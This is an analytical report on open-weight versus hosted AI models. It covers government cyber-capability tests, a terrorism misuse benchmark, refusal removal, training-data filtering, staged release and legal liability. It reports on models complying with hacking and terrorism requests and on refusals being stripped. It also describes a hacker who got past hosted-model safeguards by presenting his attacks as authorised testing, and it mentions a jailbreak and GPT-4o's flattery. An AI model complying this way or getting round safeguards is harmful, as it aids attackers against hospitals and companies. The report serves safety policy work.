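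The size of the largest models gives some protection against misuse. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, the file would take about 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. Most people therefore use such a model through a company that hosts it, and that company could monitor them. But a user who dislikes one host's rules can choose another host or rent the machines directly. Smaller open-weight models also run on a desktop computer.

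Trained refusals are the main safeguard that remains when someone downloads a model's weights, and they are often weak even before anyone tampers with them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes tests of a Chinese open-weight model by the US government's evaluators. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, even when the evaluators added a public jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working exploit and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

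The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. This result is starker than CAISI's, but the two are compatible if SaferAI's tasks were worded more like ordinary technical work than like CAISI's openly malicious requests. Either way, an attacker who wants help with hacking currently has few refusals to remove.

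### A benchmark for terrorism

Removing refusals matters more for requests that models usually turn down. Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists from exploiting technology, published a pilot benchmark in July 2026 that tested 27 models, 23 open-weight and four hosted. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorism, covering 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse it had catalogued. Some requests stated a harmful purpose, some gave no purpose, and some claimed to come from a researcher. The testers made each request once and used no jailbreaks.

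The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they first refused or warned the user, then supplied the content anyway. About a third of answers gave meaningful help beyond what an ordinary search would find. When the testers changed the stated purpose from harm to research but kept the technical content the same, compliance rose from 17% to 42%.

Other people had already removed the refusals from two of the 27 models, both open-weight, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. But the unmodified open-weight models were not consistently worse than the hosted ones. The safest models in the pilot were Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's Claude. A developer can therefore train an open-weight model to refuse about as well as a hosted one, but can't prevent other people from removing the refusals after release.

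The pilot averaged about 90 answers per model, roughly one for each combination of misuse and stated purpose, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. The results for the two modified models are too extreme to be a fluke of wording, but two is a small sample. A model that agrees to everything may also give instructions that fail, especially since removing refusals can damage its other abilities. But the pilot asked each question only once, which is an easy test for a model to pass, and a persistent person would probably get more out of the unmodified models too.

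### Why people want the weights

A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can summarise patients' records without sending them to another company, though it has to secure the server itself. Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works internally, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on access to weights for some of its safety research.

Open weights also make a customer less dependent on a supplier. A shutdown like Fable 5's in June 2026 cannot affect a business that runs its own copy of an open-weight model, because nobody else can change or withdraw that copy. Customers can choose among competing hosts, which helps keep prices down.

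Defenders also benefit. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

These benefits are hard to quantify. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, so they had to infer them from research on open-source software, which by one study's estimate will contribute about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run. That estimate may not apply to open-weight models, because open-source software has had decades to spread and is more open than most of them.

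### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models have so far trailed the best hosted ones. AISI measures this lag in hacking ability by matching an open-weight model with an earlier hosted model that scored similarly, then counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

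AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a finished program does. It rated 18 as suitable for a technical person without security training, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for someone with three to ten, and eight for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

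AISI also used *The Last Ones*, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and has to plan and carry out the rest by itself. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking.

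AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The four-to-seven-month estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which was further behind on the network attack.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run, at the prices their developers advertised:

| Test | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
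|---|---|---|
| One network attack using 100 million tokens | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) or $1.19 (V4-Pro) |
| Average narrow task that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| Average narrow task that both Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro always solved | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (V4-Pro) |

An attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra runs help a lot if success depends partly on luck, but only a little if the model gets stuck at the same step every time. Actual costs may differ, since AISI ran the open-weight models on other companies' machines.

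AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the narrow tasks, because it has fewer simulated networks than tasks and can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune them for the tests. It tested only hacking. It could not predict whether open-weight models would soon match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

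### Kimi catches up with Mythos 5

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, days before Moonshot was due to publish K3's weights. In *The Last Ones*, a multi-step attack test, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. K3 was also tested on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The best American models used about 20 of these flaws to run code of their choosing, the most serious outcome, while K3 did so with none.

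K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The weights were not yet public, so Moonshot could have screened requests with classifiers, as other hosts do. Openness was therefore not the only reason the safeguards were weak.

In October Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more training. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison but did not need to modify or jailbreak Kimi, which refused no requests. The details in the table come from Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

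| Simulated network | Difficulty | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | The attacker starts inside a small company network with antivirus software and basic protections | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | The attacker starts outside, and the machines have security updates | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10, though the best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
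| Zero Energy | The network has no known way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The test had too few attempts to show which model is better. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the result puts the two models in roughly the same class. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. The networks again had no active defenders, and AISI cautions that the results don't show either model could break into a well-defended network.

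K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so AISI believes the lag has broadly held. Other estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on a combined measure of hacking ability. Epoch AI, the research group that published Barry's analysis, found an average lag of four months in general ability during the first part of 2026.

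Even with a steady lag, the danger can grow because the downloadable models keep getting stronger. Anthropic still checks who may use the Mythos models for hacking, but since early November, anyone who can pay for the computers has been able to run a model in the same class as Mythos 5 without any such check.

Hosted models have since improved. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest network, which both Kimi and Mythos 5 had failed to beat. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best hosted models in 2027.

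### Are restrictions on hosted models pointless?

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), written two weeks after the US government restricted Anthropic's models, argues that routine hacking no longer needs a frontier model. Uren adds that attackers can remove the weak safeguards on open-weight models, and that even a well-guarded hosted model cannot tell a criminal from a hired security tester. He therefore thinks governments should focus on securing computer systems and prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on their own computer.

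Uren's main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS studied his files and found that he often typed vague requests and let the models work out the details. He presented the attacks as authorised testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren believes the hacker could have done the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a personal computer.

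The case is good evidence that hosted models' safeguards were weak when he used them, but it gives little support to the claim that restrictions don't matter, because he chose two hosted models and nobody has tested whether Qwen would have worked equally well for him. It also predates the much stricter classifiers on Fable 5.

*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) goes further and argues that restrictions make people less safe. Saxe expects attackers to avoid hosted models, where specialist teams can watch and block them, so he thinks restrictions mainly hurt defenders. He also expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, because defenders are more numerous, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. Anthropic has banned hundreds of accounts for hacking, which suggests that attackers have not avoided hosted models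 as much as he expects. They may avoid them more as open-weight models improve.

The usual reply is that a delay of several months gives defenders time to prepare. How much the delay helps depends on how quickly they fix flaws. Suppose a new hosted model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and its developer shares it only with defenders, who fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month. If an open-weight model catches up after five months, attackers will find about 330 flaws still open, or about 110 if it takes ten months. But if defenders fix only 5% a month, about 770 flaws will remain after five months, and the delay will have achieved little.

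Glasswing partners first used Mythos Preview in April, nearly seven months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. During that time, a small firm without access to a Mythos model could install the updates that the partners' work produced, but it couldn't use one to search its own software.

That time is useful only while the hosted model is clearly ahead, as it was in June. A month later, K3 was better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model, but it could not take full control of its target through any of the 41 browser flaws, so Uren was premature in calling the debate moot. By November he was closer to the truth, at least for attacks on small company networks. A restriction on a model like Mythos 5 therefore loses much of its value after about half a year, and a government that imposes one should probably plan for it to end.

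Restricting access to hosted models may also lengthen the lag between them and open-weight models. Anthropic and US security agencies say that some developers of open-weight models have used distillation to copy the abilities of hosted ones. If distillation explains much of these developers' progress, limiting access to hosted models slows it. Nobody has published a good estimate of how large the slowdown is.

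The argument that a lag gives people time to prepare is harder to apply to biology. Many companies can install a software update within days, but a country may need years to improve its hospitals, air filtration and vaccine production. A five-month lag would do little to prepare it for an engineered virus, so whether an open-weight model ever acquires the dangerous ability matters more than how soon.

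### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer can try to prevent that by leaving the relevant material out of the training data. The resulting gap in the model's knowledge is present in every downloaded copy, whereas a classifier is separate software that a user can choose not to run.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got better at exploiting security flaws as training continued. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

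The company then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each model received the source code of real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system, along with the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. Each had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores for two other models on the same test.

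| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but this 9.5-point loss was only about a sixth of the 57.2 points the unfiltered version had gained over K3. AISI tested the filtered version in December and still found it comparable to Mythos 5.

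Filtering may be especially difficult for hacking, because finding and repairing a flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting one. Dangerous knowledge about viruses may be easier to separate from the rest of biology, but Moonshot's test doesn't address that. People who have the weights can also train the model on the material that was filtered out, so filtering helps most when that material is hard to find.

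Moonshot defends the release of K3.1 Pro by comparing it with other models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not publishing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro weaker than hosted models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argues that open models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review.

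This comparison leaves out safeguards. Classifiers and account bans limit what the public can do with Fable 5, but not what anyone can do with a downloaded copy of Kimi. An open-weight model can therefore add risk even if a hosted model is better at hacking. Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing a comparison with and without filtering, which other developers could copy.

### Attacking the model before release

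Before publishing a model's weights, developers could also try to remove its refusals and strengthen its dangerous abilities, then test the result to see what somebody could do by retraining it for harm. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to try removing the refusals and publish the results. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and found that they still did worse than o3, its hosted model at the time.

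Most published tests are less demanding. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place and describes its misuse results as a lower bound. AISI used K3.1 Pro as released. These tests show what a careless attacker can get from a model, but a skilled one may get more.

A test of this kind can rule out a release but can't guarantee that one is safe. People may invent better ways to retrain the model a year later, when the developer can no longer withdraw it. The developer also needs to be willing to keep the weights private if the results are bad, even after spending heavily on a model it had promised to publish.

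### Publishing in stages

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a developer opens a model further only when there is credible evidence that the developer can control the risks. A small model that translates documents might go straight to the public, while a model that can attack a company network might stay hosted or go only to vetted researchers. De Gregorio would restrict specific dangerous abilities and leave the rest of the model open, for example by requiring identity checks for the parts most useful for hacking. He acknowledges that this is technically challenging. The restricted abilities would have to be separable from the rest, and Moonshot's experience suggests that hacking can't be separated from programming.

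A tiered system also needs developers to agree on the tiers. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and that the White House's voluntary review reportedly did not cover open models. China may impose its own limits. AsiaOne reports that in October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find software flaws. The effect would depend on whether China treats publishing weights as an export.

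Moonshot already offers each model through its own service before publishing the weights. Outsiders can therefore test a model while the company can still withhold the weights, but the gap has been short. For K3 it was 11 days, and the British and American testers published preliminary results four days before the weights were released. For K3.1 Pro it was 12 days, and AISI published its results on 8 December, about five weeks after the weights were released.

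## What is lost when access is restricted?

A developer that delays a model's release or shares it only with vetted partners also keeps it from people who would use it well. In the spring of 2026, for example, some American banks could search their software with Mythos Preview while European banks were still asking for access. How much people lose depends on what they can use instead and how long the restriction lasts.

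### What the vetted defenders found

The Project Glasswing partners' results are the best guide to what defenders without access were missing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, most of the roughly 50 partners each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software within a month. Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

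*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Mozilla's earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6, a public model that found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks. The difference between that result and Mythos Preview's suggests that defenders with only public models were missing many flaws, though Mozilla may have searched longer the second time. But Firefox users benefited without access to Mythos Preview, because they got the repairs in an ordinary update.

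Anthropic has also used its models to search open-source software and publishes a running count. The table gives the figures from Anthropic (2026) for 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, more than half without an outside check | 5,087 |
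| Known to be patched | 629 |

Maintainers, the people who look after these projects, had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and calls the result a "staggering failure". Cornelißen explains in *Glasswing* (2026) that VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's record, while the higher count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers are known to have released a fix. Neither number includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft made to their own products, which outsiders can't count.

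VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding, and it doubts that the rest were much use to them. That may be right, but the number would also be low if giving defenders a head start had worked.

### Volunteers and hospitals

Volunteer maintainers' main problem was a lack of time, which access to the strongest model would not have solved. Some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and found one minor flaw among them, according to Cornelißen. VulnCheck says that by November, curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service and had yet to assess nine.

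Companies that searched their own code patched flaws faster than open-source maintainers who received reports from Anthropic, even with a weaker model. Anthropic reports that customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The flaws may have differed in difficulty, but a company can assign paid staff to its own code, while a volunteer has to work through an outsider's report in their spare time.

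Industry groups have started to supply some of the missing labour. Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies, removes duplicate reports and prepares fixes for maintainers. It had developed more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects by late June, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026).

Hospitals depend heavily on software that other organisations write. They have little money for security tools, can't easily take clinical systems offline for updates, and run some old systems that will never get a patch. In Becker's *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos*, the digital chief of Baptist Health South Florida complains that healthcare seemed to be absent from Glasswing's partner list. At first, Glasswing's partners could not share their findings with hospitals because Anthropic had required them to sign nondisclosure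 agreements, a rule it later relaxed.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme, including some in healthcare, power and water, bringing the total to around 200. It estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, so by that estimate the programme had reached at most one in a thousand. But the programme protected many more people than its size suggests, because Anthropic chose partners whose software many others rely on. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

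Some people in healthcare worry more about opening access too quickly. TechTarget reports that Health-ISAC, which health organisations use to share information about threats, cited the security-testing tool Cobalt Strike as a warning. Criminals have long used pirated copies of it. A customer can't copy a hosted model in the same way, but each new organisation given access adds employees whose accounts a criminal could steal.

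### Countries that had to wait

In April, several American banks had access to Anthropic's Mythos model but European and British banks did not, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026). Germany's central bank urged the EU to demand access, The Next Web reported, because without it banks could not realistically test their defences against an attacker who had such a model.

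The European Commission spent weeks asking Anthropic for access without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI meanwhile offered its own security model to the Commission's AI Office and to European governments and businesses. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU had gained access after about three months.

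The American order of 12 June caused more alarm because it took away a model that people could already use. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that a British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Few of them can have depended on a model that was three days old. The greater worry was that Washington could also take away a model that hospitals did depend on. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, said Europeans had "always known, but never really felt" how dependent they were.

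European governments and companies want more AI of their own, but building it will take years. Nine days before the cut-off, the Commission proposed a package that aims to triple Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. It targets €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission had not settled how to pay for it. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* sets out the French developer's plan for up to one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030. In Britain, a group that includes the defence company BAE Systems announced plans for a national frontier model.

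Europeans disagree about whether building frontier models is worth the money. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, who would benefit if Europe chose to build, called the choice "build or surrender" in an October essay. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, leans towards using AI rather than building frontier models, according to *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026). Wachter suggests smaller, more efficient models, since a gap of a few percentage points in ability may not justify an expensive race.

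Chinese open-weight models are a quicker alternative, but the cut-off can't explain much of their popularity. In *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) reports that Chinese companies made the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many models, in the week of the cut-off, but the order came only on the Friday. Price is a more likely reason, since a million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5.

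A Mistral customer made a similar choice, replacing Mistral's models with the Chinese models Qwen, GLM and Kimi and running them on European servers at half the cost, according to Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* (2026). Mistral is French, so fear of the US government would not have been a good reason to switch. The customer can keep its copies whatever happens abroad, but Chinese companies still decide what the next versions can do and set their terms of use.

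Restrictions may also weaken safety if they push more organisations towards models run on their own servers, because the developer can't ban an employee who misuses such a model.

### Stronger models behind closed doors

Delaying a release doesn't stop the developer from using the model or training the next one. In Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, the commentator Andrew Curran predicts that the gap between public and internal models will therefore keep widening. Mowshowitz instead expects the public to stay a fixed amount of time behind.

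If progress speeds up, a constant delay in public access gives a developer's staff a growing advantage. For example, if the best models double in some ability every four months and the public gets each one two months late, the staff's best model has about 1.4 times the ability of the public's. If the ability starts to double every two months, the same delay means the staff's best model has twice the ability of the public's.

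Insiders could use early access to develop products before competitors or find flaws in other people's systems. Officials could use it for spying. Voters and legislators would be debating rules for models weaker than the best ones that exist. Outsiders can't easily measure the gap, because companies don't have to announce what they have. In one known case, partners had Mythos Preview nine weeks before the public got Fable 5, and staff had it even earlier.

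*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are good reasons to give different groups different access, but objects that a few companies and officials decide who gets what, often by criteria that outsiders can't see. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, gives the AI Office published legal powers to request access to a model and evaluate it. Published powers would not make access equal, but they would at least make it clear who may examine a model and why.

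### Does gradual release reveal problems early?

OpenAI defended its staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 partly as a way to give "people time to assess the properties of these models". On this view, society adapts better to a series of small increases in capability than to one large one. A long restriction can make the next increase larger, because the developer may skip the model it held back and release a stronger successor.

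Some evidence suggests that outsiders find problems the developer missed. In April 2025, ordinary users noticed GPT-4o's excessive flattery after OpenAI had released an update. Fable 5's bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak, but officials received a report of a narrower one within three days of the launch. RUSI adds that developers admit many of their tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so the results may not apply to real use.

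But the Fable report came from researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, and they might have found the jailbreak without a public release. The case shows the value of more outside testers, some of whom could be vetted. A better test of the claim would compare what vetted testers and the public each found in the same model over the same period, but nobody seems to have published one.

Public release probably has its clearest advantage in revealing problems that arise in ordinary use. A few hundred security experts might never notice that a chatbot encourages lonely people to harm themselves, because they don't use it as lonely people do. Someone still has to look for these problems, though. The dating apps that used Claude to deceive their customers had thousands of users, but their instructions looked ordinary. Learning from public use is a poor plan for biological weapons, because the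 first sign of a problem might be an attack.

### Researchers whose requests are blocked

Good measurements of what legitimate users lose are scarce. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5 measure how often its classifiers interrupt people, but not how many of those people were doing legitimate work or whether the weaker model's answer was good enough for them.

The trial by Yu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much help security testers could lose. Skilled testers with an AI agent scored more than twice as high as those without one. But the agent ran on a DeepSeek model, so a tester whom Claude refuses to help can still get much of that help elsewhere, unless a client forbids Chinese models. The loss then depends on how much better the blocked model is than the best permitted substitute, and the difference may be small.

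Biologists may have lost more. From June until Anthropic retrained the classifier in August, Fable 5 passed nearly all their questions to Opus 4.8. Biologists lost little if Opus could do the job, but those who needed Fable's extra ability to interpret an experiment lost about two months. Virologists and drug designers who needed it lost more, because the new classifier still blocks much of their work. Researchers could measure this loss by giving the same real tasks to two groups of scientists, one with the vetted version and one with the public version, and comparing how much each group completed.

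### When does a delay become expensive?

Mowshowitz thinks little is lost in the first few weeks of a delay, because companies need some of that time anyway and often rush their releases. This seems right for open-source security. Maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, so a wider release of Mythos Preview in April would probably have added to their backlog.

More is lost when restrictions last months rather than weeks. Mowshowitz put Chinese models about nine months behind American ones, so a two-month delay would cut the public lead to seven. AISI estimated the lead in hacking at four to seven months, so the same delay would use up roughly 30% to 50% of it. The risk to hospitals and small firms without access also grows each month, because attackers have more time to steal a similar model or obtain one from a careless developer.

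Some losses continue after the restriction ends. A company that has rebuilt its product around Kimi may not switch back when Fable returns, and a government that has started building data centres won't stop just because Washington reverses its decision. A sudden cut-off is particularly likely to cause such losses, even if it lasts only 18 days, because customers can't plan for it.

The best argument for accepting these losses is that a developer can end an overlong delay by releasing the model but may be unable to undo a premature release. This is most true of open-weight models, but even the developer of a hosted model can't take back instructions that someone has already saved. In May, Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough for a public model of this class, which was a good reason for Anthropic to wait until it had built them.

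The argument is stronger for a long restriction on a few dangerous abilities than for an equally long restriction on a whole model. Blocking detailed help with virology for a year would burden some virologists, but programmers and lawyers would hardly notice. Withholding the entire model for a year would make all of them wait, including people who could have used it to repair software.

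## How do contracts and laws divide responsibility?

Some people will be harmed through a language model, and some will use it to harm others, even if the company releases it carefully. The developer, the business that built a product on the model and the person who typed the request may then blame one another. Contracts settle part of the question of who is responsible in advance, while legislators and courts are still working out the rest.

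Suppose a small company builds a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It pays a developer for access to a hosted model, adds its own instructions and puts the chatbot on its website. A woman with epilepsy asks the chatbot how to stop taking her tablets. It gives her a schedule that is much too fast, and she has a serious seizure. Another user says he is writing a crime novel, asks which drugs are dangerous for someone with a heart condition, and uses the answer to poison his wife.

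| Person or company | What they promised | How they could have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Access to the model, usually with no guarantee that its answers are right | Train the model to send such patients to a doctor, and look for suspicious requests |
| Company | To follow the developer's usage policy | Have a pharmacist handle questions about stopping a drug |
| Woman with epilepsy | To accept terms that probably told her not to rely on the answers | Ask her doctor |
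| Poisoner | To obey the law and the terms of use | Not commit the crime |

The poisoned wife promised nothing and could have prevented nothing.

Two real lawsuits resemble the first case. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor says that bad advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. Neither claim involves another company between OpenAI and the user, because OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself.

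### What the contracts pass on

A business that builds on a hosted model has to accept the developer's usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has rules for everyone, stricter requirements for high-risk uses that could seriously affect people, and guidelines for particular products, such as consumer chatbots and services for minors. Healthcare is a high-risk use, so a company that uses the model to give medical advice would have to tell its users they were dealing with AI and have a qualified person oversee the advice.

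An older, more specific policy in Anthropic's archive required a professional to review the content before it reached consumers and made the business responsible for its accuracy. Taken literally, this rules out a chatbot that answers medical questions instantly, because a pharmacist would have to approve every reply. A company might let the chatbot explain what a leaflet means and pass anything about changing a dose to the pharmacist.

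According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, the high-risk requirements apply when consumers see the output, but not when one business supplies another. If the chatbot advised only hospital pharmacists, the company would not have to meet these requirements. That is reasonable as long as the pharmacists check its answers, but people tend to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 similarly forbid tailored medical or legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The word "appropriate" leaves the business to decide how much involvement is enough, though others may review that decision if something goes wrong.

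Developers can enforce these policies by cutting off a customer, but they often can't see whether the customer complies. The medicine company's requests look the same to the developer whether or not a pharmacist reads the answers. The patient usually can't enforce the policy, because she is not a party to the contract. For the same reason, the contract can't take away her right to sue the developer.

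A contract can change who finally pays. Many business contracts contain an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. Suppose the woman wins $1 million from the developer, and the medicine company has promised to indemnify the developer. The developer can then claim the $1 million from the company. If the company has only $200,000, the developer still loses $800,000, so a large developer has a financial reason to care what its small customers do.

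### Licences that nobody monitors

The medicine company could instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. Its agreement with the developer would then be the licence that came with the model.

Some licences set few conditions. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows almost any use and disclaims responsibility for the results. Meta's Llama licences are stricter. They include an acceptable use policy that forbids, among other things, practising medicine without a licence, and anyone who passes the model on must include Meta's licence with it. BigScience, the research collaboration that released the BLOOM model in 2022, used a "responsible AI licence" that requires each new recipient to accept the same restrictions on use.

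A licence gives permission on certain conditions. If the medicine company breaks them, it loses the permission, and the developer can sue if it finds out. The law is also unsettled on whether copyright protects a model's weights, since a computer program produced them. If copyright doesn't protect them, the developer may be able to sue only people who agreed to the licence, not someone who got the file from a friend.

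Licences work best against businesses that have a public product and something to lose. A hospital's lawyers, for example, will probably read the licence and refuse to approve a use it forbids. Terms such as Meta's won't deter someone who is prepared to commit murder.

### Europe's division of duties

The EU AI Act puts duties on companies regardless of their contracts. In the example, the developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, and the medicine company is the provider of an AI system because it built the chatbot and markets it under its own name. If a clinic offers the chatbot to its patients, the clinic is the deployer. The patients have no duties as deployers because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use.

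The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, including by attacking them, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the weights secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

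Developers of free and open models don't have to supply the documentation, unless the model is in the most capable group. Publishing the weights therefore doesn't excuse a frontier developer from testing, but it does make some of the other duties hard to fulfil. A developer can hardly keep the weights secure after giving them to everyone, and it may never hear about a serious incident on someone else's computer.

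The medicine company's duties depend on what it built. If its chatbot only explains leaflets, the company mainly has to make clear to users that they are not talking to a human. A chatbot that counts as a medical device needing outside approval is "high-risk", and so is a system that decides which emergency patients doctors should see first. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the automatic logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

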